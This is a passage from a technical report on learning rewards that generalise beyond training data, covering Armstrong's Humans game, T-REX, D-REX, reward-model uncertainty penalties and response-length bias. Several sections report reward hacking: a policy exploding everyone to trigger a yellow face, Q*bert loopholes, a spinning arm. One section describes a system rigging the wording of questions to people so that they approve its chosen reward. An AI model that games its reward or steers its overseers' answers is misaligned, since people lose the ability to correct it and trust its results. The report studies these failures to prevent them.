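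Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the story to values. In his example, the training set gives high ratings to real happy people and low ratings to real suffering. Probably nobody would think to include mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, so the data would not determine whether the dolls should get high ratings too. A safe learner would have to identify the dimensions its training data leave ambiguous and ask about them. But a system with no sense of relevance might spend two weeks asking about wind patterns and altitude, and the programmers might lose interest long before it asked whether the people need brains.

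Soares and Fallenstein had already named this task inductive ambiguity identification in a 2014 MIRI research agenda. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) kept the name in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and reviewed possible methods. One is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data, answers when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. Under certain conditions, including that a correct hypothesis is in the set from the start, it asks only a limited number of questions and makes no critical errors. The efficient algorithms known at the time handled only simple kinds of hypothesis.

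To look for a missing candidate, the Arbital page also suggests generating new examples of the learned concept and testing whether a classifier can tell them from the real positive examples. If it can, the real examples have something in common that the learned concept leaves out.

### Caution, questions and rigged answers

Armstrong proposes two responses for a system that has detected that its reward is ambiguous. One is to be conservative, for instance by judging each policy by its lowest score under any candidate reward, or by a smoothed version of that minimum. In the table above, pursuing smiles and pursuing clicks each have a worst case of 2, while the compromise has a worst case of 5. A conservative system would therefore choose the compromise, even though the compromise scores lowest on the equal mix.

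The other response is to ask people for more labels. The best questions are about situations where the well-fitting candidate rewards disagree, particularly when no single policy can satisfy those candidates together.

Asking people stops being reliable when the system can predict their answers. If one wording of a question would lead people to favour smiles and another would lead them to favour clicks, the system can choose its own reward by choosing the wording, and people will still approve it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, examines the setting where this risk arises, in which an agent learns its reward and optimises for it at the same time. Armstrong's first remedy is a set of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, so that the system can prefer the honest ones. This works until the system is capable enough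 to get either answer using only questions that count as honest. It could then also influence how people label the questions.

He argues that at that point people have nothing left to teach the system, so it must extend its values by its own judgement, perhaps with an extra layer of conservatism. He told AXRP that asking the human is "more of a practical stopgap for current systems". The proposal therefore loses its human check at the level of capability where an error would do the most harm, and the outcome then depends on how well the system extrapolates on its own.

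### A yellow bar and a yellow face

In 2026 Armstrong tried simple versions of these ideas in a small game called Humans. People fleeing danger enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they expire. One key makes the rightmost person drill through the obstacle in front. Another makes that person explode, which clears some blocks but kills the person and anyone nearby. A large frowny face then appears to mark the mistake. The true reward is the number of people who escape, and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue.

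The agent first had to learn the reward from recordings of a person playing well. A reward model took the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue as input, and learned to recognise when the reward went up. It was almost perfect on held-out recordings. But Armstrong also made artificial frames in which a person escaped and the bar stayed still, and others in which the bar grew and nobody escaped. The growing bar triggered the reward model far more readily than the rescue did. The two always happened together in the recordings, and a lengthening patch of yellow is much simpler to detect than a person leaving the screen.

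Training a policy on this reward made a harmless mistake disastrous. The frowny face, which was there as a safety measure for human players, is also yellow and covers the bar. It produced a much stronger response than any real rescue, so the policy learned to make it appear by pressing the explosion key as fast as possible, which blew up everybody. Both failures from the start of this report contributed: the bar was a spurious feature, and a patch of yellow that size lay far outside the training range.

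Armstrong then had the agent check its own reward, without telling it anything about bars, faces or people. It compared the states that scored highly in the recordings with those that scored highly under its new policy. Some difference was inevitable, so as a control he split each group into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, which gave four sets of about 400 images. A classifier separated the recorded successes from the policy's successes within its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate levels 0 to 9 from levels 10 to 19.

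A difference of this kind shows only that the policy is doing something new, which might be an ingenious way to save people. The agent could have shown a person both sets of images at this point, but Armstrong continued without human input. He added the policy's high-scoring states to the training data as examples of low reward and trained a second reward model. This corrected reward is an estimate of what the reward would be if the first one were wrong. A policy trained on it pressed the drill key continually, which is close to the best strategy in this game. Its high-scoring states were hard to distinguish from the recorded successes, which was evidence for the corrected reward.

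### Two rewards and five mixtures

The agent now had two candidate rewards and some evidence for the second. Armstrong compared five cautious ways of combining them. Two maximised the worst case, either state by state or over a whole episode. The other three put the rewards on a common scale and added them, with equal weights, double weight on the original, or double weight on the corrected one.

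Both worst-case methods saved nearly everyone. A weighted sum of the two rewards did almost as well when it favoured the corrected reward, but was disastrous when it favoured the original. Equal weights gave middling results that varied widely, because the corrected reward pushed the policy towards saving everyone and the original pushed it towards blowing everyone up.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. We scale both rewards so that the best policy for each gets 1. Suppose drilling earns 0.4 under the original reward. It earns something because rescues make the bar grow, but less than the face does.

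| Policy | Original reward | Corrected reward | Worst case | Equal sum | Original counted double | Corrected counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Drill | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Drilling wins in every column except the original reward and the sum that counts it double. With these numbers, drilling loses once the original reward has more than 62.5% of the weight. A designer who did not already know which reward was faulty would have little basis for keeping the weight below that. Ranking policies by their lowest score across the candidate rewards avoids choosing weights, but it protects people only if every disastrous policy gets a low score from at least one candidate.

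### Bar-only and frozen-bar frames

A reader of Armstrong's account copied the code and tested what the corrected reward had learned, using two kinds of artificial frame. In bar-only frames, the bar grows but nobody escapes, so a reward model with the right concept would give a low score. In frozen-bar frames, somebody escapes but the bar stays still, so it would give a high score.

| Change to the training data | Bar-only frames (should be low) | Frozen-bar frames (should be high) |
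|---|---|---|
| Added the policy's high-scoring states as negatives | 0.578 before, 0.597 after | near 0 before and after |
| Added frozen-bar rescues as positives | 0.516 before, 0.191 after | rose from near 0 |

The negatives fixed the behaviour, but the corrected reward still depended on the bar, however many negatives the reader tried, up to the 720 in Armstrong's version. The small rise in the bar-only score means little, since the two starting values differ by more than that. The positives were counterfactual examples, rescue frames that the reader had redrawn with the bar frozen and labelled as successes. As few as 40 moved both scores in the right direction on levels that the reward model had not seen in training. The bar-only score fell even though nobody had labelled any bar-only frames as negative.

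A weighted sum shows why the two kinds of example differ so much. Let a frame's score be

w₁ × (rescue) + w₂ × (bar grows) + w₃ × (large yellow patch)

In the recordings, every rescue comes with a growing bar and should score 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. Explosions should score 0, which fixes w₃ at 0 but leaves w₁ and w₂ undetermined. A rescue with a frozen bar should also score 1, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. This explains why the score fell on bar-only frames, since the rescue accounts for the whole reward and the bar adds nothing. A neural network satisfies these equations only approximately, and the score came down to 0.191 rather than 0.

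Play could never have supplied those positives. The game lengthens the bar at every rescue, so no recording can show a rescue with a still bar. Exploration can turn up new ways of triggering the reward without a rescue, and developers can mark them as bad one by one. Someone had to edit the image to show a rescue with a still bar, and they had to know that the bar was the spurious feature. Armstrong's procedure did not require this knowledge, but it also never learned what a rescue was. Both of the agent's candidates were versions of the bar, so it was cautiously choosing between two wrong concepts, one of which happened to produce good behaviour in this game. KWIK learning would have had no guarantee here either, because the right hypothesis was not in the set.

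### Downstream of the strawberry

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had described the underlying difficulty ten years earlier. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he imagines two people teaching a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and the other presses a button when they see a strawberry. Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes: a strawberry is on the pedestal, and the second person sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button.

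Now suppose that the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries explains this label, but "whatever causes the button to go down" does. A concept from further down the chain can explain the accidental labels as well as those that earlier concepts explain, so it fits the labels better than the intended concept, provided that the learner understands that part of the chain. A capable system could satisfy this better-fitting concept with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

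Experiments can make the problem worse, because if the system tries a plastic strawberry that fools the second person, the button goes down and the wrong hypothesis gains support. Yudkowsky concludes that the system might have to raise the ambiguity in words or by describing hypothetical cases in detail. He also considers a conservative system, which would stay as close as possible to its positive examples and buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Armstrong's agent has the same tendency, since it would have marked an ingenious new way of saving people as a failure just because it looked unfamiliar.

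The score bar is downstream of the rescue in this sense. Two other Arbital pages explain why a good result in the game is weak evidence of what the policy is pursuing. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* sets the standard that, in a toy version of the problem, the agent should be able to fake its sense data but pursue the real goal anyway. *Environmental goals* warns that if a signal always agrees with the fact behind it, an agent that appears to have learned the fact may have learned only the signal. In Humans, a policy that saves everyone looks the same whether it is pursuing rescues or the bar.

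Armstrong is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that a system can learn the intended concept. If a system is trained on videos of happy people, the best explanation of its labels is always "videos like these", but he expects a system with a good model of the world to find "people who are happy" a close second, far ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If developers could rule out the first explanation, the system would learn the second. He told AXRP that he had not proved this. He gave 40% odds that some formula could define wireheading (a system seizing control of the measurement of its own reward) clearly enough to exclude it. The replication is slight evidence that ruling out one explanation is not enough, because with the frowny face excluded, the next explanation that training found was still the bar.

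### Do values have an outside test?

Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that extending values is harder than extending factual knowledge. Bad concepts in a factual model eventually cause prediction errors, so scientists can refine them, as they did with heat, or drop them, as they did with vitalism. But a system told to avoid human suffering has to redefine "suffering" rather than drop it when its understanding of the world changes, and no measurement will show that it chose the wrong definition. He argues that even unlimited observation and computing power would leave some moral choices open.

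One objection is that people's judgements are themselves facts. A comment on Arbital's page about ambiguity holds that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications, so the difficulty would be making the system act on its prediction. Armstrong agrees that knowing what people would choose is different from following it, so he wants to build the extension of values into the system's goals explicitly. But he does not think predicted approval can serve as the test, because it depends on people understanding the situation and not having been misled or pressured. In unfamiliar situations, those conditions need extending too. A reply on the wiki similarly argues that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what users want, cannot start by taking those concepts as given.

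Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a different problem. The Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is always in a state that no training data covered. If someone has always wanted a high bank balance, the data fit both "high" and "high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then low". Beyond that length, the two rewards are opposites, r and −r, and conservatism doesn't help. Their average is zero for every policy, and the worse of the two is highest when r is zero, so the system would have no reason to do anything.

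Armstrong conceded that mixing does not work for strictly opposed values, and called conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method. He also gave three reasons to discard the reversal. First, a real change of preference would show in a person's behaviour. Second, if asked, people would say they did not want their values to flip when a blockchain grew. Third, strange extensions in opposite directions, such as caring twice as much and ceasing to care, should roughly cancel. When Filan asked why these opposite extensions should be treated as equally likely, Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, which asks why past regularities should continue.

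That comparison weakens the contrast between facts and values. Learning facts also requires assumptions that the data do not supply, and preferring stable, simple values may be as reasonable as preferring stable, simple laws of nature. But someone who expects the wrong law of nature will eventually see a prediction fail, while a system with the wrong extension of "suffering" could go on indefinitely without any such signal, unless people can still object.

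Armstrong also holds that current language models lack the human ability to notice that a description has left out what matters. He tested this with a disguised version of the story in which Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. In Armstrong's version, a man grips a small pale fellow by the neck and says that it is too stupid to be human. Claude 5 Fable, an Anthropic model, recognised the resemblance to the Diogenes story but still classified the pale fellow as human. A reader objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. The test does not distinguish poor generalisation from a lack of information.

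Armstrong acknowledges that his programme depends on a judgement that all these difficulties are one problem. He divides that problem into recognising when a situation is new in a way that matters for values, finding the features to use there, and making a good decision. In Humans, the classifier did a crude version of the first step, and the policy trained on the corrected reward made good decisions. The second step, finding the features, failed without affecting the score, and the failure was discovered only because a reader drew frames that the game could never produce.

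## Ranked demonstrations: using a reward beyond the best example it was trained on

Armstrong's agent treated unfamiliar high-scoring behaviour as suspect, but some robotics research tries to produce it. A person who plays a video game badly, or cannot steer a robot well, may still be able to tell a poor attempt from a worse one. If a reward model can learn the person's goal from such comparisons, a policy trained on that model might beat every attempt the person recorded.

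Older methods rarely learn a reward that is useful beyond the best example they were trained on. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded behaviour, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrator was doing nearly as well as possible. A policy trained on that reward can gain little by behaving differently. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which instead looks for a reward that explains why some recordings rank above others.

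T-REX gives each state s a reward r(s), adds up the rewards over a recording, and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the totals:

P(B ranks above A) = σ(Σ r(s) over B − Σ r(s) over A)

Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so T-REX compares thousands of short excerpts, each given the rank of the recording it came from. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

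Suppose three recordings show a robot covering 2, 4 and 6 metres, ranked from worst to best. A reward proportional to distance fits the ranking and gives a 20-metre run a higher score than any recording. But a reward that peaks at 6 metres and then falls fits the ranking equally well. T-REX works only if whatever improves along the ranking keeps improving beyond the best recording, which can't be confirmed from the ranking alone.

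### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking recordings takes effort, and attempts of similar quality are hard to put in order. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) automated the ranking in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then makes the copy act at random some fraction of the time, say 25%, 50% or 75%, and ranks the resulting attempts from least to most random. T-REX learns a reward from that ranking.

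D-REX works only if the demonstrator is better than random and more noise makes performance worse. The second condition held closely in the games and robot tasks that the researchers checked. The learned reward gives positive weight to features that become less common as noise increases, and no weight to features that are equally common at every noise level.

Both papers tested their methods on Atari video games, using partly trained agents as demonstrators. For T-REX, the researchers ranked the recordings by true score but hid the on-screen score and number of lives, which the reward model could have used as a shortcut, like the yellow bar in Humans. The table gives the average score from the best of three training runs.

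| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX policy | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 134 | 247.9 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | n/a | n/a |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 850 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 |

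T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and with two simulated robots. Its policy for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, scored 972.9, compared with 187.7 for the demonstration. Its policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 2,072.0, compared with 1,167.9.

### Did the rewards themselves extrapolate?

A good score does not prove that the learned reward was right, so the T-REX and D-REX teams also compared predicted and true returns on recordings better than any in training. T-REX's predictions stayed accurate in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but were much less accurate in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, T-REX's policy still scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, because it had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy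 off the edge of the board. D-REX's policy used a known loophole in Q*bert that gives almost unlimited points. The Q*bert scores are therefore poor evidence that either reward captured what the demonstrator was trying to do.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a weakness in D-REX, whose ranking loss uses only the order of the noise levels. With three recordings, the loss is lowest when the middle one's total reward is halfway between the totals of the other two. If the others have 0% and 100% noise, the middle one therefore gets the same total whether it has 1% or 50% noise. Errors in this spacing matter beyond the best demonstration, where the reward has to extrapolate the slope.

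When they reran D-REX, the correlation between its learned reward and the true one was 0.845 for HalfCheetah, 0.621 for a four-legged robot called Ant, and −0.023 for Hopper. Their alternative fits an S-shaped curve to the relation between noise and estimated performance, then trains the reward to match the curve. This and a better way of generating the noisy recordings raised the three correlations to 0.941, 0.970 and 0.940.

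Pairs of excerpts can also have the wrong labels. Konar, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used T-REX to control how a simulated mobile network spreads its traffic. They trained on the worst 70 of 100 recordings and tested on the best 30. In two traffic scenarios, the correlations between predicted and true returns were 0.98 and 0.99 on the training recordings, but 0.83 and 0.53 on the better ones. About 35% of the excerpt pairs had the wrong label because a bad controller at a quiet hour can look better than a good one at a busy hour. Taking both excerpts from the same hours cut the errors to about 15% and raised the correlations on the better recordings to 0.94 and 0.93.

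Brown, Goo and Niekum also worked out when a learned reward is certain to produce a policy better than the demonstrator. Write J for the true return, γ for the discount applied to later rewards, and e for the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Improvement is guaranteed if

J(best possible policy) − J(demonstrations) > δ + 2e / (1 − γ)

where δ measures how far the trained policy's behaviour differs from that of the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.05 per state, the last term is 10. If the reward in each state lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, and a demonstrator who falls more than 10 points short of the best policy (plus δ) leaves enough room. The difficulty is the phrase "in any state", which includes states that no demonstration reached. The theorem assumes that the reward is accurate there, and this is the very thing that extrapolation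 puts in doubt.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also show that comparisons can narrow down a reward quickly. If each comparison cuts the set of possible weights at random, seven are enough to rule out 99% of the set. But they acknowledge that nobody can draw such comparisons in practice. When two features always rise together, as accuracy and length did in the earlier example, further comparisons rule out little more.

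### When the data already include good behaviour

The robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, described at the start of this report, look like an easier test. They produced their recordings as D-REX does, by adding noise to a policy, but that policy was already fully trained on the true reward. The recordings therefore included examples of the task done well, and although the reward model didn't have to extrapolate beyond its best example, policies trained on it still learned the wrong behavior.

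In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force used, but the reward model's input also included distractors, the irrelevant features mentioned earlier, such as joint speed. In the recordings, joint speed had a very weak positive correlation with reward, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The policy learned to fold the arm and spin it far faster than in any recording, so even this small weight produced a large score. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors.

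Mistaken labels made matters worse. In one set of experiments, a simulated annotator with realistic randomness mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high, but the policies did much worse. For the feeding robot, the researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards over two sets of situations, with a lower figure meaning closer agreement:

| Labels used to train the reward | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on the policy's own behaviour |
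|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| With errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

Judged on its training data, the reward learned from faulty labels looks like the better of the two.

Hiding a core feature from the reward model hurt performance even more. When the model's input left out what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted input succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. The policy trained on the learned reward also moved much further from the reward model's training data, with a KL divergence of 45.7, compared with 4.7 when the reward model had the full input.

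These results seem to contradict those of T-REX, which tolerated errors in about 15% of its pairs on the Hopper task. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight Atari games when trained on rankings from online workers that were right 63% to 88% of the time. The difference may lie in the tasks. Tien and colleagues also tried HalfCheetah, and with enough comparisons the learned reward there roughly matched the true one. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the reward model receives directly as input. Scratching an itch requires the right contact, movement and force together. The reward model never learned that combination, even though its inputs included every measurement it needed, and performance improved sharply once the researchers added an explicit signal for a successful scratch.

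### Choosing which recordings to compare

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks to study the problem when the recordings are fixed in advance. In one, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A reward model that learns to reward still water will also reward an agent for stopping anywhere.

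Their remedy, IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), changes which comparisons people make. The reward model keeps a range of plausible values for each of its weights. IMPEC picks the recording whose rank would narrow those ranges most, and a person compares it with recordings already ranked until its place is clear. Recordings of equal quality share a place. Placing a recording among 100 others takes about seven comparisons, and its position then implies a label for each of the 100 pairs it forms with them.

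On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's policies averaged a return of 17.65, against 8.70 for standard preference learning, mostly because the model learned the wrong goal altogether in fewer runs. The methods performed similarly on two tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the statistical evidence is modest, with five runs of each. They also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to labelling errors. One wrong answer can misplace a recording in the ranking and so mislabel many pairs. If the agent stops only at the goal in every recording, no choice of comparisons can help.

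### How networks continue a trend

A reward model's output beyond its training range depends partly on its network's activation function. The networks in T-REX and in Tien and colleagues' experiments used ReLU units or a close variant. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces, the outermost of which extend indefinitely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of trained ReLU networks become almost linear soon after leaving the data, in any direction away from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks.

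A learned reward therefore continues its last trend without limit. T-REX needs this when the goal is to run faster. But it causes serious problems in the earlier example of answer length, where quality peaks and then falls, and for an arm that gains a little reward from each increase in speed.

Xu and colleagues also show that a ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Spurious correlations break this condition because they leave out some combinations, such as a camel on grass.

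The proof does not automatically cover the smoother units used in many recent networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a test of a network built from one such unit, GELU. The network's output kept growing in magnitude on both sides, even though a single GELU's output grows in a straight line on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite tendency in networks with images or text as input. As the inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant, close to the best single answer a model could give without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed internal constants determined the output.

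Some of these networks predicted rewards, which were 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on its constant prediction will make the cautious choice and abstain.

A reward model trained on preference pairs has no such safe default. Reverting to a constant would stop the reward from rising indefinitely, but training fixes only the differences between scores, so the constant could still be higher than the score of good, familiar behaviour. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this reversion, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network. Training a policy also involves searching for inputs with high scores, so it may find these exceptions.

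The two patterns can coexist because the studies moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues looked at increasingly large values in a fixed direction, while Kang and colleagues used rotations, noise and changes of visual style. The spinning arm seems closer to what Xu and colleagues studied.

### Keeping the policy where the reward is reliable

Developers who don't trust a reward beyond its data can discourage the policy from going there. One way is to train several reward models from different random starting points and lower the score wherever they disagree:

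penalised score = average score − k × variance of the scores

Suppose three models score a familiar response 4, 4 and 4, and a strange one 10, 6 and 2. The averages are 4 and 6, so the strange response ranks higher. Its variance is 10.7, and with k = 0.5 its penalised score drops to 0.7, below the familiar response's 4.

All the models have to stay in memory while the policy trains, which in practice limits how large each can be, as Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. The models also learn from the same data, so they may share a mistake. In the earlier example where accuracy and length always rise together, training never changes the difference between their two weights. Any disagreement among the models about a long, inaccurate answer therefore comes from their random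 starting weights, and models that start with similar weights will agree on the wrong score.

Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents each response as a list of numbers, e. They compute

uncertainty = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all training responses

Here b and λ are constants, I is the identity matrix, and M measures how much training data lies in each direction. Suppose that λ = 1 and that 99 training responses are represented by the same unit vector, along which accuracy and response length rise together. A new response with the same representation has an uncertainty of 0.1b. A response represented by a perpendicular unit vector, along which response length rises while accuracy falls, has an uncertainty of b.

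The calculation takes little compute, but its justification assumes an infinitely wide network, and it can only detect differences that the representation captures. Penalising each response separately also tends to be too cautious, because it assumes that every score is wrong in the worst way at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the single set of final-layer weights, within the plausible range, that would be worst for the policy as a whole, and train the policy against those weights.

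Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, constrain the situations that a policy reaches. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero in the situations it visits. They count a policy as reward hacking if it raises the proxy but ends up with less true reward than the base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

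gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If ρ = 0.8, the proxy has risen by 2 and χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25 instead, the lower bound falls to −1.25, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same state, but small differences in those actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their constraint with hand-written proxies, such as average speed in place of commuting time. The policy trained on average speed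 alone blocked the motorway on-ramps. In the table, higher (less negative) numbers are better, and the last column gives the share of the possible improvement over the base policy that the constrained policy achieved.

| Task | Proxy alone | Base policy | Proxy with constraint | True reward | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
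| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

The constraint prevented disaster in all three tasks. In the pandemic simulation, however, it also prevented most of the possible improvement, presumably because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. These figures are for the constraint strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not identify without access to the true reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover any state that the base policy never visits, so it doesn't help someone who wants a robot to do something no demonstrator has done.

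Tien and colleagues used a similar penalty, but it made their robots perform worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the training data, then froze it, which gave the policy a second model to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining their classifier alongside the policy, which may explain their better result.

### Extrapolation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses T-REX, sometimes in a more limited role. In *TROFI* (2025), the reward model learns from a ranked subset of recordings and then labels every step in a larger collection. A policy can then train offline on that collection. Some labels may be wrong, but the reward model only has to score behaviour already recorded.

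The guarantees described here extend beyond recorded behaviour only under conditions that are hard to check. Either the true reward must be linear and the data must cover every direction, or the learned reward's error must be small in states that nobody has visited. The alternative is to let the policy try new behaviour and have people judge it. Tien and colleagues also simulated this, over 50 rounds. In each round they took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and trained the reward and the policy further. Accuracy on held-out pairs remained very high, but the robots still failed at their tasks.

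## Response length: what happens when one bias is penalised

So far this report has used length as an invented example, but it is also the best-documented bias of the reward models behind chatbots. Open preference datasets favour longer responses only mildly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and colleagues in which the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. Yet when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, the correlations between score and length were 0.55, 0.67 and 0.72.

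A likely reason for the jump is that the labels are much noisier than the scores. Annotators disagree, make slips and notice errors that a reward model cannot detect, so length explains only a small part of their choices. The score reflects only what the reward model has learned, and length is very easy to learn. If length and everything else the model has learned contribute equally and independently to the spread of scores, the correlation between length and score is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if annotators care little about length.

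Some of the correlation between length and score is justified, because a longer answer can contain more of what the reader needs. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Length is therefore partly a spurious feature and partly a sign of completeness, which is a core feature, so a remedy that removes all of length's influence can also remove useful information.

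### RM-Bench

RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, separates style from correctness. It starts from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response in chat, code, mathematics and safety. A language model rewrites each response into plainer versions, so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

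| Correct response | Incorrect response: short | Incorrect response: detailed | Incorrect response: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

On the Easy split, the correct response has the richer style. On Normal the styles match, and on Hard the incorrect response has the richer style. A reward model that always preferred the richer style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. The model that topped the benchmark's original ranking scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Its overall score of 70.1% doesn't show this drop. An average would also fail to show the opposite bias, because a reward model that had learned to dislike long answers would lose accuracy on Easy and gain it back on Hard.

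### Penalties, projections and separate heads

One blunt remedy is to balance the training data for length. When Singhal and colleagues did this with WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

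Developers can instead leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from its score:

new score = score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

Someone has to choose the constant λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Park and colleagues built a similar penalty into DPO. In one of their settings, on summaries of online posts, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% at one penalty strength and 44% at another. They described the fall as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

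Projection replaces the chosen constant with an estimated one. Developers take a fixed set of responses and fit the scores as closely as possible with a weighted sum of measured features:

score ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × accuracy

The developers then use score − g₁ × length as the corrected reward. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for length and 1 and 3 for the other two features. If the developers refit the weights to the corrected scores on the same responses, they will get 0, 1 and 3, because subtracting 2 × length lowers the length weight by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. This follows from how linear fitting works, so an audit that checks the length weight on these responses will always pass, whether length was spurious or useful and whether the correction helps or harms.

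ODIN, a method by Lichang Chen and colleagues (2024), trains a reward model with two output heads, pushing one to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers discard the length head before they train a policy. The remaining head had almost no correlation with length on held-out data and kept most of its accuracy. Policies trained on it scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model when their responses were equally long.

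ODIN did less well in later comparisons. Bu and colleagues found that an ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected one and lost 31%, although they compared the two after equal training rather than at equal length. Their version keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, since some prompts call for long answers. It won 37% and lost 28%, with responses averaging 228 tokens instead of 261.

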